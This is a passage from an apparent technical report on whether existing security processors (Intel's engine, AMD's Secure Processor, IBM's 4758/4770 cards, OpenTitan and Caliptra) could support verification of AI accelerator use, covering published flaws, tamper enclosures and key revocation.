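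Both processors could plausibly enforce a licence by refusing to start a server. They are poorly placed to meter an accelerator because its work happens on another chip. Intel's engine can send requests to the host's main memory, but Intel says a properly configured host can block them, and the owner configures the host. The more realistic uses are checking start-up firmware, reporting power use and attesting to a monitoring program on the host CPU. If that program ran inside AMD's TEE, its attestation would depend entirely on the Secure Processor's signature.

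### The 2017 flaws in Intel's engine

In 2017 Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies reported flaws in the engine's firmware. Intel (2017) reviewed the code and in November published advisory INTEL-SA-00086, which covered the first eight generations of its Core processors and several server lines. The most serious flaws were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. They let an attacker with local access run code in the engine's kernel.

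Such an attacker could impersonate the engine, which made its attestations unreliable, and could run programs that the operating system could not detect. Most of the flaws required local or physical access to the machine, which its owner has.

New firmware fixed the overflows, but an attacker might already have copied the engine's keys, so Intel also had to supply new ones. It did this using its Capability License Service, a program on the host, and told customers that they had to update both the firmware and this program to fully restore their machines.

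Intel could not send the firmware directly to owners because computer and motherboard makers customise it, so it told owners to wait for an update from their machine's maker. It listed repaired firmware for six of the eight Core generations. It planned no update for the two oldest affected firmware versions because it no longer supported them. A regulator who relied on such an engine would need a promise of repairs for as long as the chips stayed useful, which for a smuggled or resold accelerator could be much longer than the manufacturer intended.

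### Flaws in permanent code

A manufacturer puts the first start-up code in read-only memory so that attackers can't change it, but this also prevents the manufacturer from fixing mistakes in chips it has already sold.

Intel made such a mistake in the engine's boot ROM. When the engine restarts, the hardware that keeps other components out of the engine's memory is off, and the boot ROM takes several hundred microseconds to turn it on. During that time, another component running malicious firmware could read or change that memory. An attacker could take control of the start-up code and obtain the engine's attestation keys. According to SecurityWeek, a partner reported the flaw, CVE-2019-0090, and Intel published an advisory in May 2019, before Positive Technologies found it independently.

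Positive Technologies demonstrated the attack on a system whose manufacturer had not completed the final locking step. On a properly locked machine, an attacker would first have to compromise a component that can reach the engine's memory. Intel released firmware that closes the known routes and, starting with its Ice Lake generation, changed the hardware so that the protection is on from the start.

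Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* describes the flaw as permanent, while Intel says that its latest firmware mitigates known attacks. The firmware is mostly adequate against thieves and malware, but much weaker against an attacker who owns the machine. On some chipsets, it protects the engine by blocking the dangerous memory requests before each restart. The boot ROM, which is supposed to check the firmware, therefore depends on that firmware for protection, and an owner can remove the protection by writing an older release back to the flash.

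Intel acknowledges that its updates cannot prevent someone with physical access from restoring firmware with the 2017 flaws. Hardware rollback protection would prevent this, but four of the eight affected chip families that Intel lists do not support it, including the chipset for the first Xeon Scalable servers. An owner of one of those servers could therefore undo Intel's fix years later.

The flaw did not affect Intel's SGX, except for two features that the engine supplies to it on PCs, a secure clock and a counter that cannot run backwards. An expiring licence needs such a clock, and a usage meter needs such a counter. Intel also warned that an attacker could make the power readings untrustworthy on servers with Node Manager.

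Unlike most owners of Intel computers, many owners of the Nintendo Switch wanted to break the security of their own machines. The console runs on Nvidia's Tegra X1, a mobile chip, and accepts only software that Nintendo has approved, but these owners wanted to run their own programs or pirated games. In April 2018, about a year after the console went on sale, independent researchers published a flaw in the chip's boot ROM, CVE-2018-6242, that let anyone with physical access and a USB connection run unapproved code before the normal checks. Nvidia could not repair the chips in consoles already sold. Nintendo put corrected chips in later consoles and could still ban modified consoles from its online service.

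iPhone owners gained something similar in 2019 from Checkm8, another boot-ROM flaw. Ermolov compared it with the one in Intel's engine, as TechCentral.ie's *Intel CSME flaw is unpatchable, researchers warn* reports. Nintendo's position after 2018 is probably the closest to a regulator's. A regulator could reject reports from chips with a broken boot ROM and stop new sales to their owners, but the chips would go on working. AI accelerators are useful without an online service from the manufacturer, so a ban would hurt their owners less than it hurt a console owner who wanted to play against friends.

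### Voltage faults on AMD's server processors

A boot ROM can also fail when its code is correct. Buhren, Krachenfels and two colleagues attacked AMD's Secure Processor by briefly lowering its supply voltage while it checked the public key. Occasionally this caused an error that made the processor accept the researchers' key instead of AMD's, and it would then run their firmware.

| | Result |
|---|---|
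| Processors affected | All three EPYC generations that supported SEV in 2021 (Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3) |
| Access needed | Physical access to a server's main board |
| Equipment | A microcontroller for about $30 and a flash programmer for about $12 |
| Preparation | Under four hours for the Zen 3 processor |
| Success rate after tuning | Between one and two attempts in a thousand |
| Average wait for a success | 13.5 minutes on Zen 1, 46.5 minutes on Zen 3 |

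The low success rate hardly mattered because the equipment restarted the processor and tried again about every three seconds. The equipment was also small enough to leave inside a normal server case.

With this control, the researchers could load altered SEV firmware that decrypted a customer's virtual machine. The attestation would still pass, because the signed measurement covers the virtual machine, which the altered firmware did not change. They could also extract the secret from which the processor's attestation key is derived and sign false reports on any computer, including reports about servers they had never touched. Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that SEV's remote attestation was broken on all three generations. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

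An owner could use this, like the 2025 attacks on server memory, to forge evidence that an approved monitoring program was running. The equipment costs $42, and a buyer could do the work at home on a single second-hand processor.

No software update can make a boot ROM immune to voltage faults. Buhren and Krachenfels suggest circuits that detect sudden voltage changes and start-up code that repeats important checks, both of which would require new chips. They doubt that moving the voltage regulator inside the chip would be enough, because electromagnetic pulses can cause similar errors without going through the power supply. The open-source OpenTitan processor is designed with defences against such faults.

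### Tying a key to a firmware version

AMD had already tried to limit the damage from stolen keys. In the original SEV, each processor had one permanent attestation key, and an attacker who extracted it through a firmware flaw could keep using it after AMD fixed the flaw. SEV-SNP replaced the permanent key with one that changes with the firmware's security version.

The Secure Processor starts with a secret unique to the chip and puts it through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The number of repetitions depends on the version number *v*, which runs from 0 to 255:

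secret for version *v* = the chip's starting secret, hashed (255 − *v*) times

Firmware version 10 gets a secret hashed 245 times, and version 12 gets one hashed 243 times. Anyone with the version 12 secret can hash it twice more to get the version 10 secret, so new firmware can still produce old keys when a customer needs them. Attackers who steal the version 10 secret would have to reverse the hash to get the version 12 secret, so AMD can respond by releasing version 12, and verifiers can refuse anything older. The real calculation repeats this for several pieces of firmware in turn, and the processor derives the signing key from the final result.

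The scheme works only if the attacker never obtains the starting secret. Firmware flaws usually expose a secret partway down the chain, but the Berlin researchers took control immediately after the boot ROM, where they could obtain the secrets at the top. They then derived valid keys for every version, including those AMD had not yet released. A verifier who demanded the newest firmware would have accepted their signatures.

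Buhren and Krachenfels propose hashing the firmware's code into the secret instead of its version number. An attacker who ran altered firmware would then get a key that matched only that firmware. However, every update would change the key, even one unrelated to security, and a machine could no longer produce the keys for an earlier release. Cloud companies might find that inconvenient, but a regulator trying to prevent rollback would probably welcome it.

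*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on EPYC Milan, AMD's Zen 3 server processor, that requires no physical work. The researchers ran their own code on a legacy release of the Secure Processor's firmware, extracted the root secret and forged attestation reports. This attack is more dangerous for governance than the Berlin attack because an owner can repeat it on a whole fleet.

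### Device keys, shared keys and revocation

How much one successful attack is worth depends on how the manufacturer distributed its keys.

| Secret extracted | What the attacker can forge | What revocation means |
|---|---|---|
| A signing key shared by a whole chip model | Reports from every chip of that model | Every owner's chips lose their attestation |
| A unique key on one chip, tied to a firmware version | Reports from that chip on that version or an older one | The owner updates the firmware and the verifier raises the minimum version |
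| The starting secret on one chip | Reports from that chip on any version | The verifier must stop trusting that chip |

AMD's starting secrets are unique to each processor. Intel also gives each engine its own randomly generated chipset key, but it encrypts these keys with a hardware key shared by the whole chip family before storing them in the fuses. An attacker with the family key could not immediately break the other chips, because they would still need the contents of each chip's fuses. Those chips would all lose one layer of protection, though, and Intel could not give them a new family key.

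AMD encrypted much of the Secure Processor's firmware on Zen 3, but the encryption relied on a secret common to many chips. After taking control of a processor, the Berlin researchers used it to decrypt the intermediate key and could then read the firmware. Attackers with a soldering iron could therefore read code that a treaty partner would not have received on request.

Revocation means that verifiers stop accepting a key. Intel's engine used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), in which a chip proves that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is. Intel can revoke a single private key or the whole group and issue new keys. Its server sends a new key only to an engine that can prove it runs repaired firmware. The proof uses another key, which the boot ROM derives from the firmware version. An attacker who compromises the boot ROM can forge that proof, and Intel concedes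 that it can then no longer replace the keys securely. EPID's privacy would also be awkward for a regulator, who needs to know which chip a location report or an operation count came from.

Regulators would often not know which keys to revoke. Positive Technologies warns that nobody can detect the extraction of a chipset key, and a forged signature looks the same as a real one. If a regulator relied on attestations from 10,000 Zen 3 servers when the Berlin attack appeared, it couldn't tell whether all the reports were genuine. The attack takes under five hours per processor, including preparation, so one set of equipment running around the clock could extract the secrets of about 150 processors in a month.

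The regulator could keep accepting the reports and hope that nobody has cheated. It could revoke all 10,000 keys, but the servers would still run, and it could no longer monitor even the honest owners' servers. If new processors cost $5,000 each, replacing all 10,000 would cost $50 million, excluding labour and lost computing time, and somebody would have to decide whether the owners or AMD should pay. Inspectors could instead seal the servers and check a sample, which would be cheaper but would not reveal keys that an owner had extracted before the inspectors arrived.

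Revoking keys is harder still under a treaty. If an American manufacturer revoked the keys of chips in China, Chinese officials might suspect a political motive and would have little way to verify a claim about a secret flaw. A revocation rule would have to specify in advance what evidence is enough and how long owners may keep using the chips while they wait for replacements.

### Extra features and recent disclosures

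AMT, the remote management feature of Intel's engine, has had repeated serious vulnerabilities. In 2017 a flaw, CVE-2017-5689, gave attackers without a password access to AMT's functions, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports. In February 2026 Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw, with a severity score of 8.7, that let an attacker on the network disable a system without logging in. In August Intel (2026) published another high-severity advisory for AMT. Intel's server version of the firmware leaves AMT out, which reduces the risk, but the same kind of risk applies to any processor that has to share its kernel with unrelated services.

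Several recent AMD flaws came from other parts of the chip. AMD (2026) disclosed in May that a host administrator could change settings that the hardware should have locked, and might use them to run code on the Secure Processor. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, a bulletin published in June, describes how a malicious hypervisor could change the way the Secure Processor's memory requests interacted with the CPU's caches, which might make the Secure Processor copy out-of-date data. Benedict Schlüter and Shweta Shinde of ETH Zurich reported both problems, the first with Philipp Giersfeld. Debug functions have also been a weakness, as on Nvidia's boards. In February, AMD (2026) listed a flaw, with a severity score of 8.7, that let a privileged attacker enable an on-chip debug interface. heise online's *AMD plugs security leaks in crypto coprocessor and TPM* reports that in 2025 AMD released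 firmware for its Ryzen PC chips to keep privileged attackers out of the registers of the Secure Processor's cryptographic unit.

An auditor who examined only the Secure Processor's code could therefore miss the flaw. The trusted computing base also includes every setting elsewhere on the chip that changes what the Secure Processor reads or who can access it.

Buying from both companies does not guarantee that their processors will fail independently either. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-6726, a vulnerability that affected the Management Engine in more than a dozen client and server product lines and could let privileged software alter data. AMD listed the same CVE number in a disclosure about its Trusted Platform Module, a standard component for storing keys that many CPUs now implement in firmware. Club386's *AMD just confirmed its CPUs have a TPM vulnerability* traces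 the problem to reference code that an industry group supplies to chip makers. A treaty that required an Intel processor and an AMD processor to agree would gain less from the second processor if both companies had copied the same mistake.

The vendors handled these flaws better than the list might suggest. AMD sent repaired firmware for its main affected EPYC processors to server makers in November and December 2025, about five months before the May bulletin. It also published the minimum firmware versions that verifiers of SEV-SNP should require. A regulator could use them the day they were published to reject attestations from servers that had not installed the update, provided nobody had stolen the starting secrets. TechSpot reports that fixes for the TPM flaw had also been available for months when AMD disclosed the flaw.

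Intel and AMD have also kept these processors working in an enormous number of computers for more than a decade. The processors do their job for most customers, stopping ordinary malware from replacing the start-up firmware, and both companies have repaired many flaws without recalling a chip. Developers of a new governance processor would start without that experience. Much of the evidence of flaws in Intel's and AMD's processors exists because the products are widely used and attract good researchers. Similar mistakes in a small number of purpose-built processors could go unnoticed for years.

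A regulator could reasonably use the existing processors to check host software at cloud companies that want to stay in business, if it also required a minimum firmware version and carried out occasional inspections. The processors are a poor basis for a rule that has to hold even when the owner tries to break it. On Zen 3 servers, the owner can now use either a $42 hardware attack or a software attack, and AMD cannot replace the boot ROM in either case.

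## IBM's tamper-responding cryptographic coprocessors

In August 1997, IBM began selling the 4758, a small computer on a plug-in card with a 66 MHz processor, 4 MB of memory and its own operating system. The card is designed to prevent even its owner, who controls the server around it, from reading its keys or altering its programs. Its enclosure erases the keys if somebody tries to open it. Banks use such cards to protect customers' PINs, and IBM (2023) reports that the 4770, the version for its z16 mainframes, is approved for this work.

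IBM's coprocessor cards are the closest working precedent for a programmable governance processor beside a host that the owner controls. Smith (2002), one of the designers, describes the 4758 in a mailing-list message, *Secure peripheral cards*, as a general-purpose secure computer for hostile environments, and regrets that IBM marketed it mainly as a way to speed up encryption.

### Separate owners for each layer of software

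*Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998) describes four layers of software on the card. Miniboot 0 is permanent start-up code. Miniboot 1 checks and installs updates, including updates to itself. The third layer is the operating system, and the fourth is the application.

Each layer can have a different owner, and the owners do not have to trust each other. The card stores each owner's public key next to that owner's code and normally accepts an update only with the matching signature. Owners also choose whether to accept all updates to the layers below theirs, none, or only those they have countersigned. The owner of a lower layer can install an update without the higher owners' acceptance, but the card then erases the secrets of any layer whose owner has not accepted it.

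This could solve a problem with Nvidia's GPUs, where Nvidia's signature alone is enough to change the firmware. Suppose a treaty body owned the application layer and required its countersignature on any change to the operating system. If the manufacturer installed, without that countersignature, an operating system that under-reported computation, the card would erase the treaty body's signing key and the reports would stop.

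Smith and Weingart assumed that any rewritable program might turn out to be malicious, so they did not rely on signatures alone. A separate microcontroller keeps a number that returns to 0 when the card restarts and can otherwise only rise. Each layer raises the number before it starts the next one, and the microcontroller then blocks access to the earlier layer's protected memory, so an attacker who takes over the operating system at level 2 cannot read the key that Miniboot 1 used at level 1. Restarting the card resets the number but also returns control to the permanent code.

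The card also has to prove to outsiders which programs it is running. Its designers call this outbound authentication. When an owner installs a new version of a program, the layer below generates a new key pair for it, deletes the old private key and signs a certificate that names the version. A verifier who learns of a flaw in version 2 can reject that version's key and still accept version 3's. IBM's design creates a new key each time, whereas on AMD's processors an attacker with the chip's starting secret could calculate the keys of future versions. When the paper appeared, IBM had built outbound authentication only for Miniboot 1. By 2002, according to Smith, applications could also prove what they were and where they were running.

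Buyers still depend on IBM's factory, which certifies each card's first key. Smith and Weingart suggest that suspicious buyers open a sample of cards, make the others generate new keys after delivery, and accept only cards that also have a certificate from the buyer. If someone had altered 1% of a large shipment, opening 300 randomly chosen cards would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered card, provided the inspectors could recognise the alteration.

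### How the card detects and answers tampering

IBM wraps the card's circuits in several flexible sheets, each containing a grid of fine conductors, and embeds the package in resin. A monitoring circuit detects a broken conductor, a short circuit or a change in conductivity. The conductors are non-metallic and closely resemble the resin, so an attacker who removes the resin will almost certainly damage them. The only connection to the outside is a thin, flat cable that leaves between the folds of the sheets, so the sheets need no opening.

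A battery powers the monitoring circuit and the 8.5 KB of memory that holds the keys, even when the card is unplugged. When the circuit detects tampering, it connects that memory's power supply to ground, which erases the contents almost at once without help from the main processor. The circuit also holds the rest of the card in a permanent reset.

Memory of this kind can keep its contents without power if it is very cold or has received a large dose of radiation. The card therefore has sensors that detect cold and radiation and trigger erasure of the keys before either can make them persist. It also monitors its supply voltage and filters out irregular clock signals, because attackers commonly manipulate the voltage or clock to inject faults.

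These sensors also cause false alarms. A card can lose its keys because somebody stored it in the cold or changed the battery incorrectly, since it must erase them before anyone can check whether an apparent attack is real. Afterwards, nobody can reliably distinguish an undamaged card from one that an attacker has modified and reassembled. Smith and Weingart designed a procedure for reviving erased cards, but IBM's support team decided not to offer it.

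IBM's designers also refused to rely on tamper evidence alone, because they feared that a skilled attacker could reassemble a card well enough to fool trained analysts. Petrie and Aarne are more optimistic about seals and cameras, since an attacker would have to deceive inspectors across a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators. Their argument is stronger for counts of total computation than for cluster limits, which a few compromised chips could defeat.

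### What a Level 4 certificate covers

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for devices that handle cryptographic keys, and Level 4 is its highest rating. In *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, Smith, Perez and colleagues report that the IBM 4758 earned the world's first Level 4 certificate.

At Level 4, a laboratory checks that the device detects attempts to penetrate its enclosure from any direction and erases its unprotected keys in response. It also checks that abnormal temperatures and voltages do not compromise security. Other tests cover the device's interfaces, user roles, self-tests and cryptographic algorithms.

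A certificate applies only to the listed hardware and software. Cryptsoft (2000) reproduces the record of a certificate that included the 4758's operating system. That certificate rated the card Level 4 for physical security but only Level 3 overall. A buyer can therefore infer little about the programs running on a card from its "Level 4" hardware rating.

NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) gives the 4770 an overall rating of Level 4 with one set of firmware, but marks "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable. In FIPS 140-2, the version of the standard used, that category covers defences against attacks, such as power analysis and fault injection, that the other requirements do not address. The card may still have such defences, but the certificate is not evidence of them.

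Certification also lags behind software changes. The certificate lists two firmware releases, and its history contains the original approval in August 2023 and one update in March 2025. An owner who installed an urgent fix between those dates could have had a safer card that no longer matched its certificate. A regulator would need a rule for the time between a fix and its certification, because requiring the certified version could keep a known flaw in use.

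The 4770's certificate had an expiry date of 21 September 2026, which NIST set for all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates. After that date, they move to a historical list and no longer support use in new government systems. The previous card's certificate, *Certificate #4079*, had already moved there. The move reflects the standard's age, not a newly discovered weakness. Its replacement, FIPS 140-3, refers to an international standard and makes few major technical changes, according to NIST.

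As of August 2026, atsec, the laboratory that had tested the 4770, listed no newer certificate for it in its public list, *Cryptographic Testing*, although IBM could have used another laboratory. A governance rule that required a current certificate could therefore have excluded the card in September without any change to its hardware.

### Keys obtained through permitted commands

In November 2001, two researchers extracted keys from a 4758 without opening its enclosure. According to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, the card was running IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the program that banks ran to support cash machines. The researchers got the program to export all the keys it held for DES and triple DES, the ciphers that protected the cash-machine network.

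The attack required an insider with about 20 minutes of access to the card and permission to combine parts of a key. It also required a $995 circuit board and about two days of computation. In *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, Clayton and Bond later described collecting the necessary data in a single ten-minute session.

The specification mistakenly allowed one person to combine permitted commands and obtain something that should have required several people to cooperate. The enclosure had not failed, and the program had followed the specification.

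IBM released a corrected version, CCA 2.41, in February 2002. It prevented a person responsible for checking a new key from also changing it, and it tightened the rules for importing and exporting keys. But IBM included settings that turned these corrections off, for customers who wanted to upgrade for other reasons.

Giving two jobs to different employees helps protect a bank because a dishonest employee may not find an accomplice. It would be much less effective against an accelerator's owner, who could assign both jobs to loyal employees. A regulator would have to keep one of the jobs for itself, along with control of any setting that could disable the safeguard.

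An owner can attack a governance processor using only its permitted commands, even if its enclosure is perfect and its firmware is genuine. Suppose a processor that enforces licences has one command for moving unused computing time to a replacement chip and another for restoring a backup after a fault. An owner with 1,000 GPU-hours left could make a backup, move the hours to a second chip and then restore the backup on the first. The owner would then have 2,000 GPU-hours, and both chips would show valid records.

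Testing each command separately would not reveal this problem. Twenty commands can form 8,000 different sequences of three and 3.2 million sequences of five, not counting the different values an owner can supply with each command. Designers could instead try to prove that no sequence can increase the total allowance. They could also leave out commands for backup, debugging and repair, but this would make faults harder to fix.

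Smith and Weingart warned that one program on the card might use a signing command to get a signature on a message that appears to come from another program. A safe design would use separate keys for different purposes or add to each message a label that the requesting program cannot change.

### Fitting an enclosure around a GPU

IBM's enclosure is much easier to build around a cryptographic card than around an accelerator. An original PCI slot could supply at most 25 watts to a card such as the 4758, while Nvidia's B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne. The difference matters because any protective layer between a chip and its cooler adds resistance to the flow of heat:

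extra temperature = power × added thermal resistance

A layer that added 0.01 °C per watt would make a 25-watt device 0.25 °C hotter and a 1,200-watt GPU 12 °C hotter. The operator would need colder water or a slower chip to compensate.

Passing an AI accelerator's data through the mesh is also much harder. IBM could route a standard 32-bit PCI bus, which carries about 133 MB a second, through a thin cable between folds of the mesh. An H100's NVLink connections carry 900 GB a second, almost 7,000 times as much.

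Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries from a single chip to a rack. A small enclosure limits the damage from one breach but needs close integration with the GPU. A larger enclosure is probably faster to develop and can use standard server dimensions, but it has more surface to protect and more parts that can fail inside. The table shows these trade-offs for a single-GPU board and for the trays and racks of Nvidia's NVL72.

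| Boundary | Cooling | Repair | GPUs affected by one breach or false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Heat has to cross a very thin protective layer, unless the cooler is inside | Replace the sealed chip or its board | 1 |
| Board | The cooler can be inside, but air, liquid or heat must cross the boundary | Replace the whole board | 1 |
| Tray | Shared liquid pipes can pass through the enclosure | Replace the tray, including working GPUs | 4 |
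| Rack | Large pipes or a heat exchanger must serve the whole rack | Leave failed parts in place and rely on spares | 72 |

An air-cooled enclosure needs openings, through which an attacker could insert a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam that lets air through but has no straight path to the inside. Radio sensors could detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier. The liquid inside could also circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a second loop at the boundary, so no liquid would cross it.

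The 72 GPUs in the rack could alone give off 86.4 kW of heat, which would take about two litres of water a second to remove if the water warmed by 10 °C. A blocked pipe or failed pump could raise the temperature quickly. IBM's card stops working when it gets too hot and erases its keys only above a higher limit. A GPU enclosure would need a similar margin between the two limits so that a cooling fault did not trigger the tamper response.

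Repair may be a greater obstacle to sealing whole racks. If each GPU had a 5% chance of failing each year, at least one would fail within a year in about 19% of four-GPU trays and 97% of 72-GPU racks. To have an average of 72 GPUs working after three years, the operator would have to start with about 84, or 17% more. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers might accept extra costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong political support. By that guess, developers would accept this many spares only with strong political support.

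Spares also work better in some networks than others. The NVL72 connects its GPUs through central switches, so the remaining GPUs can continue when one fails. Google's TPUs pass data between neighbours in a grid, where a failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

Sealing whole racks instead of individual chips would not necessarily reduce the number of GPUs destroyed by false alarms. If each enclosure had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each year, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs could expect to lose about 100 of them a year either way. With sealed racks, the losses would come 72 at a time instead of being spread across the data centre, and the larger number of sensors in each rack could make false alarms more frequent.

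### Meshes and keys made from the enclosure

An accelerator enclosure could use a conductive mesh like IBM's. The monitoring circuit might measure the mesh's resistance, or the capacitance of a long conductor that winds back and forth through the wall. Cutting or moving the conductor changes the reading. Several independent sensors would be safer than one, because an attacker could concentrate on disabling a single sensor.

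Another method sends radio signals around the inside of the enclosure and detects changes in how they reflect. In their April 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne describe a prototype whose detection had been tested only with metal probes. Those tests do not show whether it would detect a plastic or glass tool, or whether it would work amid the vibration and changing temperatures of a liquid-cooled rack.

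A mesh could also produce the governance processor's secret key. Tiny manufacturing differences give each mesh different electrical properties, which a physically unclonable function (PUF) measures and turns into a key. The device does not have to store the key permanently, because it can recreate the key by measuring the mesh again. If an attacker drills through the mesh, the measurements change and the device can no longer recreate the key.

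A physical unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery to protect the key while the power is off. But producing the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond within milliseconds. The key also passes through ordinary circuits while the device uses it, and an attacker with suitable equipment might read it there. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest combining a PUF with active sensors, or arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those circuits without first damaging the mesh.

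### Disabling the accelerator

Erasing the keys in response to tampering works for IBM's card because the attacker wants the keys. A GPU's owner, however, wants its computing power. If an enclosure erased only the governance key, a regulator would stop receiving valid reports but the owner could keep using the GPU.

For checks on past use, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signed message confirming that it is intact, so that inspectors can investigate when the messages stop. For rules about future use, they describe several ways to disable the GPU itself.

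- **Capacitors** could store electrical energy and release it into critical circuits, permanently damaging them. Manufacturers could add them without changing the main chip. But they charge during normal operation, so the design would also have to work after an attacker cut the power.
- **Antifuses** are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under a high voltage. A chip could contain thousands or millions of them and refuse to work if the wrong ones closed. This would be harder to undo but would require a new chip design.
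- **Nanothermite**, a material that produces intense heat when ignited, could destroy parts of the chip's surface. Petrie and Aarne call this option more experimental.
- **Encrypted firmware** could make the GPU depend on a PUF key, so that damage to the enclosure would leave it unable to start. But an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, might be able to use it on every GPU of that model.

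The first three methods physically destroy hardware, so a false alarm would be much more expensive than on IBM's card. A regulator could use a milder response to a doubtful signal, such as pausing the GPU until an inspector arrived. But an attacker might use the delay to disable the sensors, which is why IBM's card responds immediately.

Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the physical protection on the current Level 4 devices from IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. But they think states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, and they cannot estimate the cost per device. That cost would depend heavily on the size of the enclosure. If each breach cost a state $100,000, breaking into an enclosure around a four-GPU tray would cost $25,000 per GPU, and breaking into one around a full rack would cost about $1,400 per GPU.

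## OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source security processors

OpenTitan and Caliptra are security processors with published circuit descriptions and start-up code, which anyone can read, simulate or build into a chip. A government that relied instead on IBM's card, or on the security processors in Nvidia, Intel or AMD chips, would have to trust a design it could not fully inspect. The ability to inspect the design could matter most in an agreement between rival governments.

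Google and its partners launched OpenTitan in 2019, and the non-profit lowRISC manages the project. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* lists three versions. Earl Grey is a stand-alone chip, Darjeeling is a block for use inside a larger chip, and Peppermint is a block for small devices such as wearables. Earl Grey chips made by Nuvoton were shipping in Chromebooks by March 2026, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), and Google expected to start using them in its data centres later that year. Rivos, a chip designer, has announced server processors that contain Darjeeling. Neither the Earl Grey chips nor Rivos's processors are available on the open market, so a treaty body would need a supply agreement or its own production run.

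AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, a smaller root of trust that chip makers can build into CPUs, GPUs and other data-centre chips. CHIPS Alliance, part of the Linux Foundation, publishes the design. It released version 2.1 in October 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). The programme it published in August 2026 included talks on version 2.2, which adds a USB connection for loading firmware at start-up (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). Neither announcement names a product on sale that contains Caliptra.

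Both projects describe their designs as ready for certification, which is a weaker claim than saying they are certified. lowRISC writes that OpenTitan "has been designed to meet" the requirements of FIPS and Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, but that certification still takes considerable effort. CHIPS Alliance (2025) calls Caliptra "FIPS 140-3 Ready" in a presentation. A certificate would normally cover the product that contains Caliptra, so each chip maker would have to obtain its own.

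### Room for a governance program

In its basic configuration, called passive mode, Caliptra measures firmware and signs the results. As the chip starts, each piece of firmware calculates a fingerprint of the next piece and gives it to Caliptra before running it. Caliptra combines the fingerprint with its existing record:

new record = hash(old record, new fingerprint)

Because a hash cannot be reversed, firmware can add to the record but cannot remove itself from it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification, gives the example of a device that moves from firmware version A to B to C without restarting. If researchers later find a flaw in B, a verifier can identify the devices that ran it, even though they now run C. But a full power cycle resets the record, so an owner could run version B, switch the machine off and restart it with C. A verifier would therefore have to request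 reports often and ask about gaps.

Caliptra's passive mode cannot accommodate a meter or a licence check. It also depends on the rest of the chip to supply correct fingerprints. CHIPS Alliance's table of threats includes manipulation of these measurements but lists no countermeasure.

The larger configuration, Caliptra Subsystem, adds a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which runs the chip maker's firmware after Caliptra has authenticated it. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025), the MCU can reset other parts of the chip, enforce security policies and reach control registers through the chip's internal network. A governance program on an accelerator's MCU could therefore plausibly read the operation counters and stop the chip when a licence ran out. The MCU has no cryptographic functions, so it would have to rely on Caliptra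 to sign the total operation count, which keeps the signing key away from the governance program.

The program would share the MCU with the chip maker's code. In a demonstration for CHIPS Alliance's *Support for VeeR EL2 with User Mode and Physical Memory Protection*, the small operating system Tock ran on a simulated VeeR EL2, the type of core Caliptra uses. The memory protection caught a program trying to overwrite memory it was not allowed to change. The same method could separate a meter from the rest of the firmware.

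| Configuration | Location | Room for governance code |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra, passive mode | Inside the accelerator or another chip | None beyond measuring and signing |
| Caliptra Subsystem | Inside the accelerator or another chip | Yes, on the MCU, if the chip maker gives it enough memory |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey | A separate chip on the board | Yes, for small programs, but other components must supply the data |
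| OpenTitan Darjeeling | Inside a larger chip | Probably, and the chip maker could connect it directly to the counters |

Memory would limit what these programs could do. The first Earl Grey has 1 MB of flash for programs and 128 KB of main working memory, about a thirtieth of the working memory IBM's card had in 1997. This is ample for a meter or a licence check but tight for classifying workloads from long records of memory traffic. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* (2025) lets the chip maker decide how much memory the MCU has, but nobody can add more after manufacture.

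Petrie and Aarne point out another advantage of a block inside the accelerator. If the factory prints the accelerator and the governance processor with the same mask (the pattern that defines the circuits on a die), a smuggler would find it harder to divert accelerators before the processor is added.

Google presents the option to take full control of the update schedule as a benefit for OpenTitan buyers. A regulator would need to withhold some of that control from the accelerator's owner to prevent the owner from replacing the governance program.

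### Defences against physical attacks

CHIPS Alliance cites the Berlin researchers' voltage attack on AMD's Secure Processor as an example of what Caliptra should withstand. Caliptra's threat model covers attackers who manipulate the chip's voltage, temperature or electromagnetic surroundings from outside the package. It excludes attackers who open the package, so it does not cover everything that a state with a semiconductor laboratory could do.

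Both projects support lockstep, in which two copies of a processor core run the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Dual-Core Lockstep (DCLS)*, the second copy runs a fixed number of clock cycles behind the first. A brief voltage fault therefore hits the two copies at different points in the program and is unlikely to cause the same error in both. The document describes lockstep as a requirement of Caliptra 2.0, but Antmicro's *Dual Core Lockstep in VeeR EL2* (2026) notes that lockstep is optional and off by default in Caliptra's core, so an inspector would have to confirm that the chip maker had turned it on.

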